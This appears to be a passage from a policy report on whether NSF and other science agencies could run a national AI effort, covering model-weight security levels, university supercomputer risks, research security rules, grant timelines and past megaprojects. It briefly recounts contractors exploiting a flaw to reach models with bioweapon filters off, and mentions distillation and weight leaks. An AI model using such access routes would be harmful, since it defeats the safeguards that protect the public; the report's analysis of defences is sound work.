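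| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no unauthorized devices; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world; supervision of everyone with access; eight layers |

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND itself concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

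The leading companies are still well short of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that the two companies were at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using new kinds of attack, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

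An incident at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that even SL3 is hard to maintain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a digital key to models they had no permission to use, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic, though nobody took any weights.

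AI is also making attackers stronger. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, warns that attackers can use AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. RAND's levels assume that only well-resourced groups can mount the hardest attacks, so a site built to SL3 may stop fewer groups each year.

The companies are responding by recruiting people from the intelligence agencies, as Constantin (2026) describes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls meant to protect AI data centres from the strongest states by 2028 or 2029, starting with the buildings, hardware and staff that take years to prepare. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach the same goal.

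Universities probably cannot stop a capable state, but the companies probably cannot either. For now, the difference is that a company's site might stop criminals and a university's might not. Universities will compare less favourably if only the companies reach SL4.

### A university supercomputing centre

The Texas Advanced Computing Center, at the University of Texas at Austin, runs large NSF-funded supercomputers for thousands of researchers at other institutions. Users typically log in over the internet, upload a program and wait for the machine to run it. Many users share the same login computers and storage. The centre's purpose is to let outsiders run their own code on its machines, which is also what an attacker most wants to do.

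In May 2020, intruders used credentials stolen from researchers to get into about a dozen supercomputers across Europe. The operators of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, had to shut out its users and replace all their passwords and login keys. At several sites, the intruders apparently wanted only to mine cryptocurrency. An intelligence service could use the same kind of access over a longer period.

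To hold a frontier model's weights at SL3, a centre like the one in Texas would have to move them off the shared supercomputer and onto separate machines with their own small staff. Outside users could query the model but could not copy files or run their own programs on those machines. More than one person would have to approve any sensitive action. The centre would also need a programme to detect disloyal staff, regular sweeps for hidden devices, decoy systems to catch intruders, and an elite outside team paid to try to break in.

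A well-funded university could probably do all this, and thousands of people could still use the model, but the university would be running something much like a company's secure data centre.

SL4 conflicts more directly with how research computing works. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Many universities have built fast networks for moving scientific data, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the whole model in under three minutes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the theft would take about 23 days, which would give guards much longer to notice. That limit would still let about 3,300 people receive text at once, at 50 words a second each. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

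At SL5, the stored weights would sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. Even approved staff would work under supervision, and the centre would need as much protection as top-secret intelligence. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could be secure only if no more than a few dozen people had access to them. A service for thousands of outside users could not work that way without a new kind of secure connection, which RAND recommends developing.

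### What NSF's research security rules cover

NSF's research security rules mostly concern researchers' foreign ties and whether they disclose them. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump signed in January 2021, requires funding agencies to make researchers disclose their foreign appointments, affiliations and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 banned "malign" foreign talent programmes, in which a government such as China's pays scientists on terms that may include handing over research or hiding the arrangement. Universities must also report gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from certain countries. Since October 2025, NSF has required senior researchers to take security training within the year before they submit a proposal, according to Portland State University's *Research Security*.

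NSF has had a research security chief since 2020, and the chief's office can review proposals and existing awards for risk. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* lists what such a review considers, including foreign research support, talent programmes, ties to organizations under US restrictions, gaps in a researcher's disclosures, and work involving critical technologies.

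In 2024 NSF announced a more systematic procedure called TRUST. Analysts check researchers' current appointments, then any failures to disclose, then the national security risks of the research itself. NSF planned to try it on quantum science proposals first, according to MeriTalk's *New NSF Framework to Assess R&D Proposals for National Security Risks*. Zhang quotes Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's research security chief, as wanting to "get to 'yes'". Keiser said NSF would rather reduce a project's risks than reject it, because rejected researchers might look for money elsewhere.

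The penalties also fall on people with grants, so the threat of losing an award does not deter a hacker working for a foreign government. In one case described by NSF, a senior researcher lost four awards worth more than $1 million in total after breaking research security and integrity rules. In another, an investigation led to a criminal conviction and a ban on federal awards.

The presidential memorandum covers computer security, but less of that part has taken effect. It requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run a research security programme that includes cybersecurity. OSTP issued guidelines in July 2024, but COGR still listed the cybersecurity standards as pending at the end of September 2025. NIST has a more practical checklist for research security plans, which covers how an institution will keep unauthorized people out of its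 data and systems and respond to a breach.

NSF has sought advice several times from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on technical and security questions. In *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), JASON concluded that foreign interference was real but that nobody had established its scale. It recommended treating failure to disclose foreign ties as a breach of research integrity, much like hiding a conflict of interest. It also supported Directive 189 and opposed new controls on unclassified basic research. In *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), JASON advised NSF to judge the sensitivity of individual projects instead of restricting whole fields.

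In *Cybersecurity at NSF Major Facilities* (2021), JASON favored letting each facility plan for its own risks over imposing one detailed set of rules on all of them. That approach makes sense for telescopes. A cyberattack in October 2022 stopped observations for about seven weeks at ALMA, an observatory in Chile that NSF helps to fund, but it did not endanger the public. A site holding the weights of a frontier AI model would need a firm minimum security standard. NSF could write one into a cooperative agreement, but it would also need staff able to tell whether the site met it.

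### Theft and false accusations at American universities

States hack universities. In March 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with breaking into the systems of 144 American universities and many abroad, largely for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the indictment, they sent professors emails that seemed to come from colleagues, captured their passwords and took more than 31 terabytes of academic data. SL2 measures should usually stop this kind of phishing.

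Cases against researchers inside universities are harder to interpret. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department pursued Chinese espionage through its China Initiative. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the initiative's cases and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors accused many of the academics of hiding ties to China rather than of theft.

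Some of the researchers charged under the Justice Department's China Initiative had lied. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in 2021 of making false statements about his part in a Chinese talent programme. But prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction against Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas. The department had ended the initiative in February 2022, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

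Fear spread well beyond the people charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Among those who answered, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower. But more than half of new American doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas, so a national AI effort could lose a great deal of talent by treating them as suspects.

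Disputes over whether security threats are exaggerated have continued. In June 2025 prosecutors accused Yunqing Jian, a Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan, of smuggling a crop fungus that they called a potential agroterrorism weapon. The fungus was already common in the United States. Jian pleaded guilty to smuggling and lying to investigators, but a prosecutor acknowledged having no evidence of evil intent, and the judge sentenced Jian to the five months already served. That September, a House committee on competition with China counted more than 1,400 papers linking Pentagon-funded research to Chinese partners. Because anyone could read the papers, the committee's complaint was about collaboration with a rival rather than theft.

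There is no publicly known case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model from an American university, but this is weak evidence of good security because universities have had no such models to steal. The record suggests that NSF's checks on foreign ties can catch dishonest applicants but can also drive away honest researchers, and that they would miss an attacker with a stolen password.

### Whether strong security would end openness

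According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an organization that wanted to protect its methods from most standard state operations would probably have to review its researchers' publications and social media posts, restrict their foreign travel, require them to report certain relationships, and limit remote work to approved places. Against the highest-priority operations, it would probably need staff with security clearances or equivalent vetting, a ban on remote work, and living quarters on site. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so requiring them would exclude many of the people who now do AI research at universities.

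Experts consulted for the study did not dispute that these measures would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost. Those from traditional cybersecurity were more doubtful about expensive physical protections, such as shielded rooms, than those from intelligence.

Locking up weights interferes less with research. A safety researcher can question a locked model thousands of times and publish every answer. But studying the model's internal workings requires far more data. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per word fragment, would generate two megabytes of data per fragment. If exports were limited to one megabyte per second, the full record of a 10,000-fragment test would take more than five hours to export, leaving no capacity for anyone else during that time. The researcher could instead run the analysis where the model is stored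 and export only a summary, but that would bring an outsider's code close to the weights.

The claim that security would end openness is therefore nearly true for a programme that wants to keep its methods from a powerful state, but much weaker for one that publishes its methods and protects only its weights, at SL3.

### Spies in the Manhattan Project

Supporters of open research point out that secrecy failed to keep spies out of the Manhattan Project. At least three people at its Los Alamos laboratory passed secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and David Greenglass, an army machinist. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the first test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project a year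 or two.

All three were insiders, so fences and guards did little to stop them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held regular meetings where they could discuss the whole problem, because he thought this would speed up the work. Openness inside the secret programme helped the research but also gave spies more to report.

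More recent secret organizations have protected their secrets no better. RAND cites breaches at several US intelligence agencies, including the theft of hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Moving work into a secret laboratory does not prevent unfair suspicion of scientists either. From December 1999, the government held Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, in solitary confinement for about nine months before dropping 58 of its 59 charges.

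Despite these failures, secrecy can limit how widely and quickly a technology spreads. If the United States had published the bomb's design in 1945, every country would have had it at once. Spying gave it to one country after years of effort. Anyone can download model weights posted online, but a spy's employer has reason to keep stolen weights to itself.

### Locked weights and scattered work

A more practical option is to publish findings and keep the weights secure, but a rival can learn a lot from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency have accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American frontier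 models. A university service with thousands of outside users would have to watch for suspicious patterns of questions, as companies do, and some legitimate research would look suspicious because a safety test may also involve asking thousands of similar questions.

Spreading research over hundreds of universities avoids creating a single target, as supporters also argue, but only if each group holds just its own work. A thief who breaks into one laboratory then gets one project. If many universities hold copies of the same model, a thief can take it from any of them. If each site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, ten sites have an 18% chance of at least one theft.

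In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. NSF could spread safety grants as widely as it likes, but it would have to keep the weights of any dangerous model at very few sites and have researchers send their questions to those sites.

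## Whether grant cycles can keep pace with AI

A secure site for studying dangerous models has little use if the models are obsolete before researchers get the money to study them. Critics of having science agencies lead the effort expect this to happen often, because NSF takes about six months to review a proposal and AI companies release new models faster than that. But review is only part of the delay, and often not the longest part.

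### From an idea to a result

A federally funded project usually has five stages. The agency issues a solicitation that fits the idea, the researcher writes a proposal by the deadline, the agency decides whether to fund it, its grants office releases the money, and the team does the work. NSF's main measure of speed covers only the third stage, from the day it receives a proposal to the day it notifies the applicant.

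NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months, according to its *How We Make Funding Decisions*. NSF (2013) reported that it did so for 78% of proposals in fiscal 2012. From fiscal 2020 to 2024 the share was between 65% and 70%, according to NSF's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan*. NSF met its target in only one of those years, 2023, just after lowering the target from 75% to 70%.

NSF's decisions have since slowed, from an average of 5.6 months in fiscal 2023 to 6.49 months in fiscal 2025, according to its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. NSF now aims for an average of six months or less. It could meet that target while some applicants waited a year, as long as it rejected others quickly. AI proposals may take longer than most. The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports that NSF has trouble recruiting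 reviewers for rapidly developing technologies.

Suppose a researcher notices a new kind of deception in an AI model on 1 January and finds a suitable solicitation with a deadline of 1 April. At its average 2025 pace, NSF would answer in mid-October. If the grants office took another month and the study took six, the result would appear in mid-May of the following year, more than 16 months after the researcher noticed the deception.

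Many researchers wait longer, because NSF rejects about four out of five proposals. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of success, only 47% of projects would have funding after three attempts, and the three decisions alone would take over 19 months. Good proposals have better odds, but the average time to a decision still understates how long it takes to get a grant.

NSF was also slow to award grants in 2026. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier. NSF did not have to return the unspent money at the end of the fiscal year, but a team that needed it in the spring had already been delayed.

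### The White House claim of "nearly two years"

In July 2026 the White House published a plan to reform federal research, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026). According to its summary, some grants take "nearly two years from submission to award", almost as long as Boeing took to design and build the first 747.

The 20-month figure is an upper limit from one part of NIH, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), and does not describe NSF. The body of the report cites NIAID and gives the figure as "up to" 20 months. NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates* says that applications funded on the first try typically take 8 to 20 months to become awards. NIAID's *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date* puts the usual time from application to project start at 10 to 12 months.

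Kratsios also estimates that a young scientist spends two to four months drafting a proposal. NSF's average decision time in 2025 and a month in the grants office bring the total to roughly 10 to 12 months before the research can start, if the proposal succeeds the first time.

### How long NAIRR took

The history of NAIRR suggests that the longest delays can come before anyone writes a proposal.

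| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | A law orders a task force to plan NAIRR | – |
| 24 January 2023 | The task force publishes its final report | 25 |
| 24 January 2024 | NSF launches a pilot | 12 |
| 2 September 2025 | NSF invites proposals for a permanent operations centre | 19 |
| 4 February 2026 | Proposals are due | 5 |
| About 1 September 2026 | NSF announces the award | 7 |

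The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, and Congress has not provided money on that scale. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. NSF started it in 86 days because it could use supercomputers it already funded and resources that companies and other agencies contributed.

The competition for a permanent centre opened six weeks after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended one. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offered a single cooperative agreement worth up to $35 million and lasting up to five years. NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The solicitation schedules the first performance review 24 months into the award, which would be around September 2028.

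The centre took 68 months to set up, and NSF spent seven of them judging proposals. Faster peer review would not have helped much, since most of the time went on planning and on waiting for money and political direction. A national effort to build frontier models would need far more money than NAIRR, so it would probably depend even more on Congress.

The pilot has supported over 800 projects in the meantime, but AI changed a great deal in the last two years of the wait. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. NSF invited proposals about a third of the way through those 22 months and announced the award near the end.

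The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the newer model could use tools such as web search and the earlier ones could not. Exam scores are also an imperfect guide to how useful or dangerous a model is. Still, a researcher who planned in early 2025 to study the best models would have found them very different by the time a slow grant arrived.

How much the delay in funding matters depends on the study. NSF generally lets researchers change their methods without asking, though they need approval to change a project's objectives. A team studying how models learn to deceive could switch to a newer model, but a plan to repair a fault in one particular model might become pointless before the money arrived.

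### Faster funding and what it gives up

Funders have tried several ways to move faster or take more risks. Most of these methods involve giving up some independent review, which is much of a science agency's appeal.

| Mechanism | Speed | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's RAPID and EAGER awards | Often weeks | Outside reviewers, in most cases |
| Fast Grants (2020) | About 48 hours | Detailed proposals and panel discussion |
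| Golden tickets | No faster than a normal panel | Agreement among reviewers |
| X-Labs | About seven months from launch to the first selections | Separate review of each project a team takes on |
| Programme managers, as at DARPA | Varies | A decision based on reviewers' collective judgment |
| Rolling allocation of computing time | Days or weeks for small requests | Most scientific review |

NSF's RAPID awards pay for urgent research, such as collecting data after an earthquake before the evidence disappears. Its EAGER awards pay for early work on untested ideas. Both have short applications, and NSF staff can approve them without outside reviewers. The awards are small, with recent limits of $200,000 for RAPID and $300,000 for EAGER, but either could pay for a useful safety test. An AI model with an unexplained fault is a good subject for a RAPID award, because its developer may change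 or withdraw it within months.

Kratsios complains that NSF underuses its fast mechanisms and often runs them behind schedule. Stone announced in September 2026 that NSF was expanding short grants with applications of only a few pages. NSF had already included some rapid short-term grants in a set of August funding calls worth over $1.5 billion in total.

Fast Grants went much further. The economist Tyler Cowen, the businessman Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started this private fund in April 2020 to support COVID-19 research. The application took about half an hour, and the fund aimed to answer within 48 hours. It gave out more than $50 million.

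Kratsios writes that the fund managed this without any significant loss of scientific quality, but his sources are an essay by the organisers and a newspaper opinion piece. The organisers surveyed the researchers they had funded, and 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened otherwise. Grateful recipients may not judge this impartially, and the survey did not compare their results with those of researchers chosen more slowly. The fund also benefited from slower institutions, because its applicants were mostly established scientists whom universities and other funders had already vetted.

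Short applications have become riskier since 2020, because AI can write them in minutes. In 2025 NIH limited each researcher to six applications a year after one submitted more than 40 in a single round. A fast AI programme would need a similar limit, or its reviewers would soon have a backlog.

Golden tickets let a single reviewer rescue a proposal, and are meant to fund riskier ideas. They don't save time, because the reviewers still have to read all the proposals first. Kratsios praises a Danish foundation's version for attracting better reviewers, but gives no results from the projects it funded.

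Distributed review, another method that Stone plans to try, is more likely to save time. Applicants review one another's proposals, so the agency does not have to recruit a panel. The Gemini Observatory, which NSF helps to fund, has used this method since 2015 to award some of its telescope time every month, and applicants hear back about three weeks after the deadline. The drawback is that applicants judge their competitors.

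DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hires programme managers for a few years and gives them wide freedom to choose and cancel projects. Kratsios credits it with GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft, but that list is weak evidence without a count of the failures. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney provide more informative evidence from ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA. They found that its managers tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. This suggests that managers take more risks than panels do, which may be good for choosing research ideas but not for deciding whether an experiment is safe.

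X-Labs borrows from that approach. It is a $1.5 billion NSF initiative to fund full-time teams of scientists and engineers, including independent organizations outside universities. Adam Russell runs it and earlier helped set up the Commerce Department's AI centre. He told Ruiz (*A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026) that he had long wondered why funders backed projects rather than teams.

X-Labs has been slow to start. NSF announced it in May 2026 and in December named the first seven teams it intended to fund, all of them developing scientific instruments. Each team begins with a trial of about nine months, in which it must show some technical progress. Any saving in time would come later, because a team with steady funding can take up a new problem without waiting for another grant. NSF has also invited X-Labs proposals on AI for physical systems, but it is too early to judge the results.

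Long grants offer a similar advantage, because an AI safety researcher who already has flexible money can start work on the day a new model comes out. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, gives selected biologists roughly $10 million over seven years and lets them change direction. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared these scientists with similarly accomplished ones on federal grants. According to Kratsios, the institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at nearly double the rate. The institute did not choose them at random, so they may have been better to begin with.

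Computing time is easier to give out quickly than money. NSF's ACCESS programme, which allocates time on university supercomputers, accepts small requests all year and needs only a short description of the work. Larger requests need a full proposal and a panel. Basing review on size helps limit waste, since a bad small project uses little computing time and the operator can stop it. But it can miss dangerous projects, because removing the safeguards from an open model may take only a small amount of computing.

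There is too little evidence to say which of these methods works best. Faherty (2026) concludes in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that nobody can yet judge most proposed reforms of NSF, because funders have run few experiments and have no widely accepted way to measure the quality of research. For AI safety, though, a fast programme that chose somewhat worse projects could still be more useful than a slow one if its results arrived while people were still using the models it studied.

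### Whether slowness protects

Slow funding can have benefits. NSF warns in its 2026 plan that reviewing proposals too quickly harms quality, while reviewing them too slowly delays research. Having enough time for review matters most for dangerous work such as the H5N1 bird flu experiments, because a funder that must answer within 48 hours has little chance of finding a specialist who can recognize an unusual hazard.

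But most of the delay at NSF probably comes from finding reviewers, scheduling panels, paperwork and waiting in a queue, rather than from scrutiny. If three reviewers each spend five hours on a proposal, it gets 15 hours of expert attention during an average wait of about 4,700 hours. NSF could shorten the queue and keep the 15 hours, or even add a reviewer to look for hazards and still decide sooner. The extra months do little for safety if nobody has asked the reviewers to look for danger.

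Slow grants also do not slow the companies building AI. Kratsios puts American companies' spending on research and development at around $700 billion a year, more than triple the combined spending of government and higher education. Only part of that goes to AI, but very little of it depends on NSF review. While a university team waits for a grant to test a model, the company that built it keeps working on the next one. Grant delays therefore tend to leave outside safety researchers further behind.

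The argument for slowness would be much stronger if a science agency controlled frontier development. If developers needed its approval to train a model, a six-month review would delay all of them and give outsiders time to study the previous generation of models. Requiring approval would take a new law, which would not bind developers in other countries. If the agency ran its own frontier project alongside the companies, its delays would slow only that project.

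An agency could instead review low-risk proposals quickly and dangerous ones slowly. It might decide within two weeks on a request to test a publicly available model, but send a plan to train a model on dangerous biological data to a hazard committee with no deadline. Someone would still have to sort the proposals quickly and correctly, which is the step where NIH's review of dangerous pathogen research failed.

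## What science agencies have built and run

To lead a national AI effort, a science agency would have to get things built as well as make decisions more quickly. Science agencies have built large projects before, but almost always through other organizations.

### What the law allows

Under the U.S. Code, NSF "shall not, itself, operate any laboratories or pilot plants". It can pay for a telescope or a supercomputer, but a university, company or non-profit has to run it. The same section directs NSF to place research with organizations "qualified by training and experience", which can include other government agencies. So NSF could lawfully pay a national laboratory or an AI company to train a model. Other departments can also transfer research money to NSF, so the funding would not all have to come from NSF's own budget.

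The current text of the NSF Act lets the President direct NSF to support applied research on national problems, but only "through other appropriate organizations" (U.S. Congress, 2022).

A lesser-known clause in the U.S. Code could cause more trouble. NSF may support work related to national security, but the work must be unclassified if another department requests it. The Pentagon could ask NSF for an open study of AI safety under this clause, but not a secret frontier model. Congress would probably have to change the law before NSF could manage a partly classified programme for the Pentagon.

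OSTP has much less to work with. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts its budget at about $8 million a year and its staff at an estimated 33 posts in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* notes that OSTP has long borrowed staff from elsewhere to do more than its budget allows. Its influence comes from its place in the White House. According to AIP's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, it helps set the science agencies' budgets and runs the council that coordinates them. An office like this can write a plan for a national AI effort and follow up with departments, but it could not supervise building a data centre.

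NASA has its own engineering centres and 36 major projects, according to GAO (2026). The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency alone oversees 28 big construction projects worth over $30 billion, though GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) found that the agency's cost and schedule overruns had grown.

The ban on NSF running laboratories itself matters less than it seems, because the Energy Department also hires contractors to run nearly all of its laboratories. NSF lacks the department's long experience supervising contractors on secure sites, and NSF's record with open projects is mixed.

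### NSFNET

NSF's most encouraging precedent for AI is NSFNET, which became the backbone of the early internet in the United States. In 1986 NSF connected its five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research centre with a network that carried 56,000 bits a second, and researchers soon overloaded it. NSF asked for proposals for a faster network on 15 June 1987 and announced a winner on 24 November. In July 1988 the new network linked 13 sites at roughly 27 times the old speed.

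Merit Network, a consortium of Michigan universities, won the competition to run the NSFNET backbone. IBM supplied computers and software, and the telephone company MCI supplied the lines. NSF paid $57.9 million over seven and a half years, and the state of Michigan added $5 million. The number of connected networks grew from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995, when NSF retired the backbone. These figures come from the project's final report, *NSFNET*, which relies heavily on the memories of people who built the network. Its praise for the partners needs some discounting, but the speed and growth are still impressive.

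NSF used a cooperative agreement because a grant would have given it too little say, and a contract is meant for buying specific goods and services. NSF staff attended the partners' meetings every two weeks but left most engineering decisions to them. Hans-Werner Braun, one of Merit's lead engineers, recalled that he could phone NSF with a proposed change and get approval without paperwork.

The Pentagon was slower in this case. In 1985 NSF gave the Pentagon's research agency $4 million to connect 40 universities to ARPANET, an older network. Steve Wolff, who later ran NSF's networking division, recalled that the work took until 1990, and by then NSFNET had made the connections redundant. Engineers installed and removed some of the equipment in the same week.

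The partners' motives explain much of NSFNET's success. IBM wanted experience with the internet's technical standards, which most campus networks already used. MCI was known for telephone calls and wanted to learn how to carry data. Both contributed more staff and equipment than they had promised. A leading AI company has much less to learn from NSF or a university consortium, so NSF would have to pay closer to the full price.

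NSFNET also did not have to deal with a determined attacker from the start. In November 1988, four months after it opened, a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled several thousand computers. Universities and agencies could repair that damage within days, but they could not undo the theft of an AI model's weights.

### LIGO and NEON

LIGO detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. Its sites in Louisiana and Washington state each have two arms four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Caltech runs LIGO with MIT under a cooperative agreement.

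LIGO began in 1984, and NSF's board approved construction in 1990, according to the project's timeline. By 1994, a Senate committee had complained of management problems and blocked new money until the board approved a better plan. AIP's *Good News for NSF’s Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994) reports that the new plan stretched construction from four years to seven and added $84.7 million to the $212 million already approved for construction and related research, an increase of 40%. A new director, Barry Barish, reorganized the team.

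The rescue worked, and Caltech and MIT finished construction within the budget and schedule set in 1994, according to an award summary on Grantome. The first detectors found no gravitational waves, so NSF paid for most of a $205 million upgrade, completed in 2015. LIGO made its first detection that September, and three of its pioneers won the Nobel Prize in 2017. It has made more than 160 candidate detections since then, according to NSF's *Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO)*.

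Few companies would have waited 31 years for a result. A willingness to wait that long would suit basic research on AI safety, which may take a long time to produce results and may never make anyone money. It would be much less useful in building a frontier model that competitors might overtake within months.

LIGO also tested its own scientists by letting a few members secretly add fake signals to the data, to see whether everyone else would find them and interpret them correctly. In 2010 the collaboration detected one of these signals, spent about six months analysing it and prepared a paper before learning that it was fake. An AI safety programme could test its auditors in the same way, by planting known faults in a model.

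NEON, a network of 81 sites for tracking ecological change across the United States, went worse. The idea came from NSF rather than from ecologists. *Will NEON Kill Ecology?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a former NSF programme director who said the agency's staff wanted biologists to get a share of its construction budget.

In May 2010 NSF's board authorized up to $434 million for a non-profit called NEON Inc. to build the National Ecological Observatory Network. Five years later, NSF learned that the project was heading for an $86 million overrun (Ambrose 2016, *In Wake of NEON Turmoil, NSF Rethinking Its Approach*). It was also 18 months behind schedule (opening statement, House Science Committee hearing *NEON Warning Signs*). NSF removed NEON Inc. and in March 2016 gave the work to Battelle, a large non-profit that helps to run several national laboratories.

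James Abrahamson, a retired general who had managed President Reagan's missile defence programme, investigated the failure. He mainly blamed weak leadership at NEON Inc., which he compared to a start-up in charge of a billion-dollar project. But he also found that NSF's supervisors generally lacked experience at first, and tried to assist the project when they should have intervened. A task force of NSF's board urged the agency to encourage people to share bad news, and noted that many senior managers stay for only four years, while some facilities last for more than forty.

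NSF learned from this. Abrahamson called its improved team for large facilities one of the best he had seen in government, and NSF's inspector general found that the agency had strengthened some controls when it hired Battelle. NEON went into full operation in 2019. By then NSF had spent about $633 million on planning, building and starting it, and Battelle later won a five-year award worth up to $416 million to keep running it, according to GovCon Wire.

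Changing the contractor created a different problem. Shawna Williams reported in *The Scientist* that NEON's chief scientist resigned after two other leaders lost their jobs without the chief scientist's input. Battelle also disbanded the project's scientific advisory panel, then reinstated it after criticism. A national AI effort under NSF would face the same risk, because the agency might promise outside scrutiny but the contractor would control the site and could make it difficult.

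Since 2008, NSF's policy has been to hold a project's approved cost fixed and build less if necessary. GAO's *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026) found that no project had exceeded its authorized cost since the previous audit, in June 2024. But four of the seven major projects under construction had been delayed by 4 to 27 months, and one Antarctic project had shrunk over the years from six buildings to one. NSF also cancelled a weather radar project after its expected cost rose by about $18 million.

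Building less is a reasonable way to save money on a research station. On a frontier AI project, saving money on security or safety testing to finish the model would be dangerous, so NSF would have to protect those parts of the budget in the original agreement.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is the best-known case of a large, open and successful government science project. It began in October 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. NIH and the Energy Department led it in the United States, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for most of Britain's part. About twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing, though five of those centres produced most of it.

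The project finished in April 2003, two years early. It cost American taxpayers about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices, slightly less than the original estimate of $3 billion. It left out about 8% of the genome, which the methods of the time could not sequence, and other scientists completed the sequence only in 2022.

At first, researchers could keep their data private for up to six months. In February 1996 the leaders of the main sequencing groups met in Bermuda and agreed on stricter rules. Each centre would automatically publish any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters, preferably within a day, and would send finished sequence to a public database immediately. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who pressed for the rules, had already worked this way while sequencing the genome of a small worm.

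Daily release stopped a centre from using its own data to get a head start in the search for disease genes, and it let the centres see who was working on what. It also made patents on raw DNA sequence harder to obtain. NIH could not simply forbid patents, because a 1980 law generally lets universities own inventions they make with federal money, but it could give the large sequencing grants to centres that agreed to publish quickly.

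A commercial project soon tested the rules. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years for about $300 million and sell access to its database. The public project divided the genome into large mapped pieces and then sequenced each one. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once and use computers to put the fragments back in order.

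The public project responded to competition from Celera by promising a rough draft much sooner and moving its final deadline from 2005 to 2003. But its daily data releases also helped Celera, which could download them while keeping its own data private. Celera's published genome used both sets of data, and scientists have disagreed ever since about how much it depended on the public data. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000.

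There is good evidence that openness helped later work. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions on each gene lasted at most two years, until the public project published it too, but they still reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20 to 30%.

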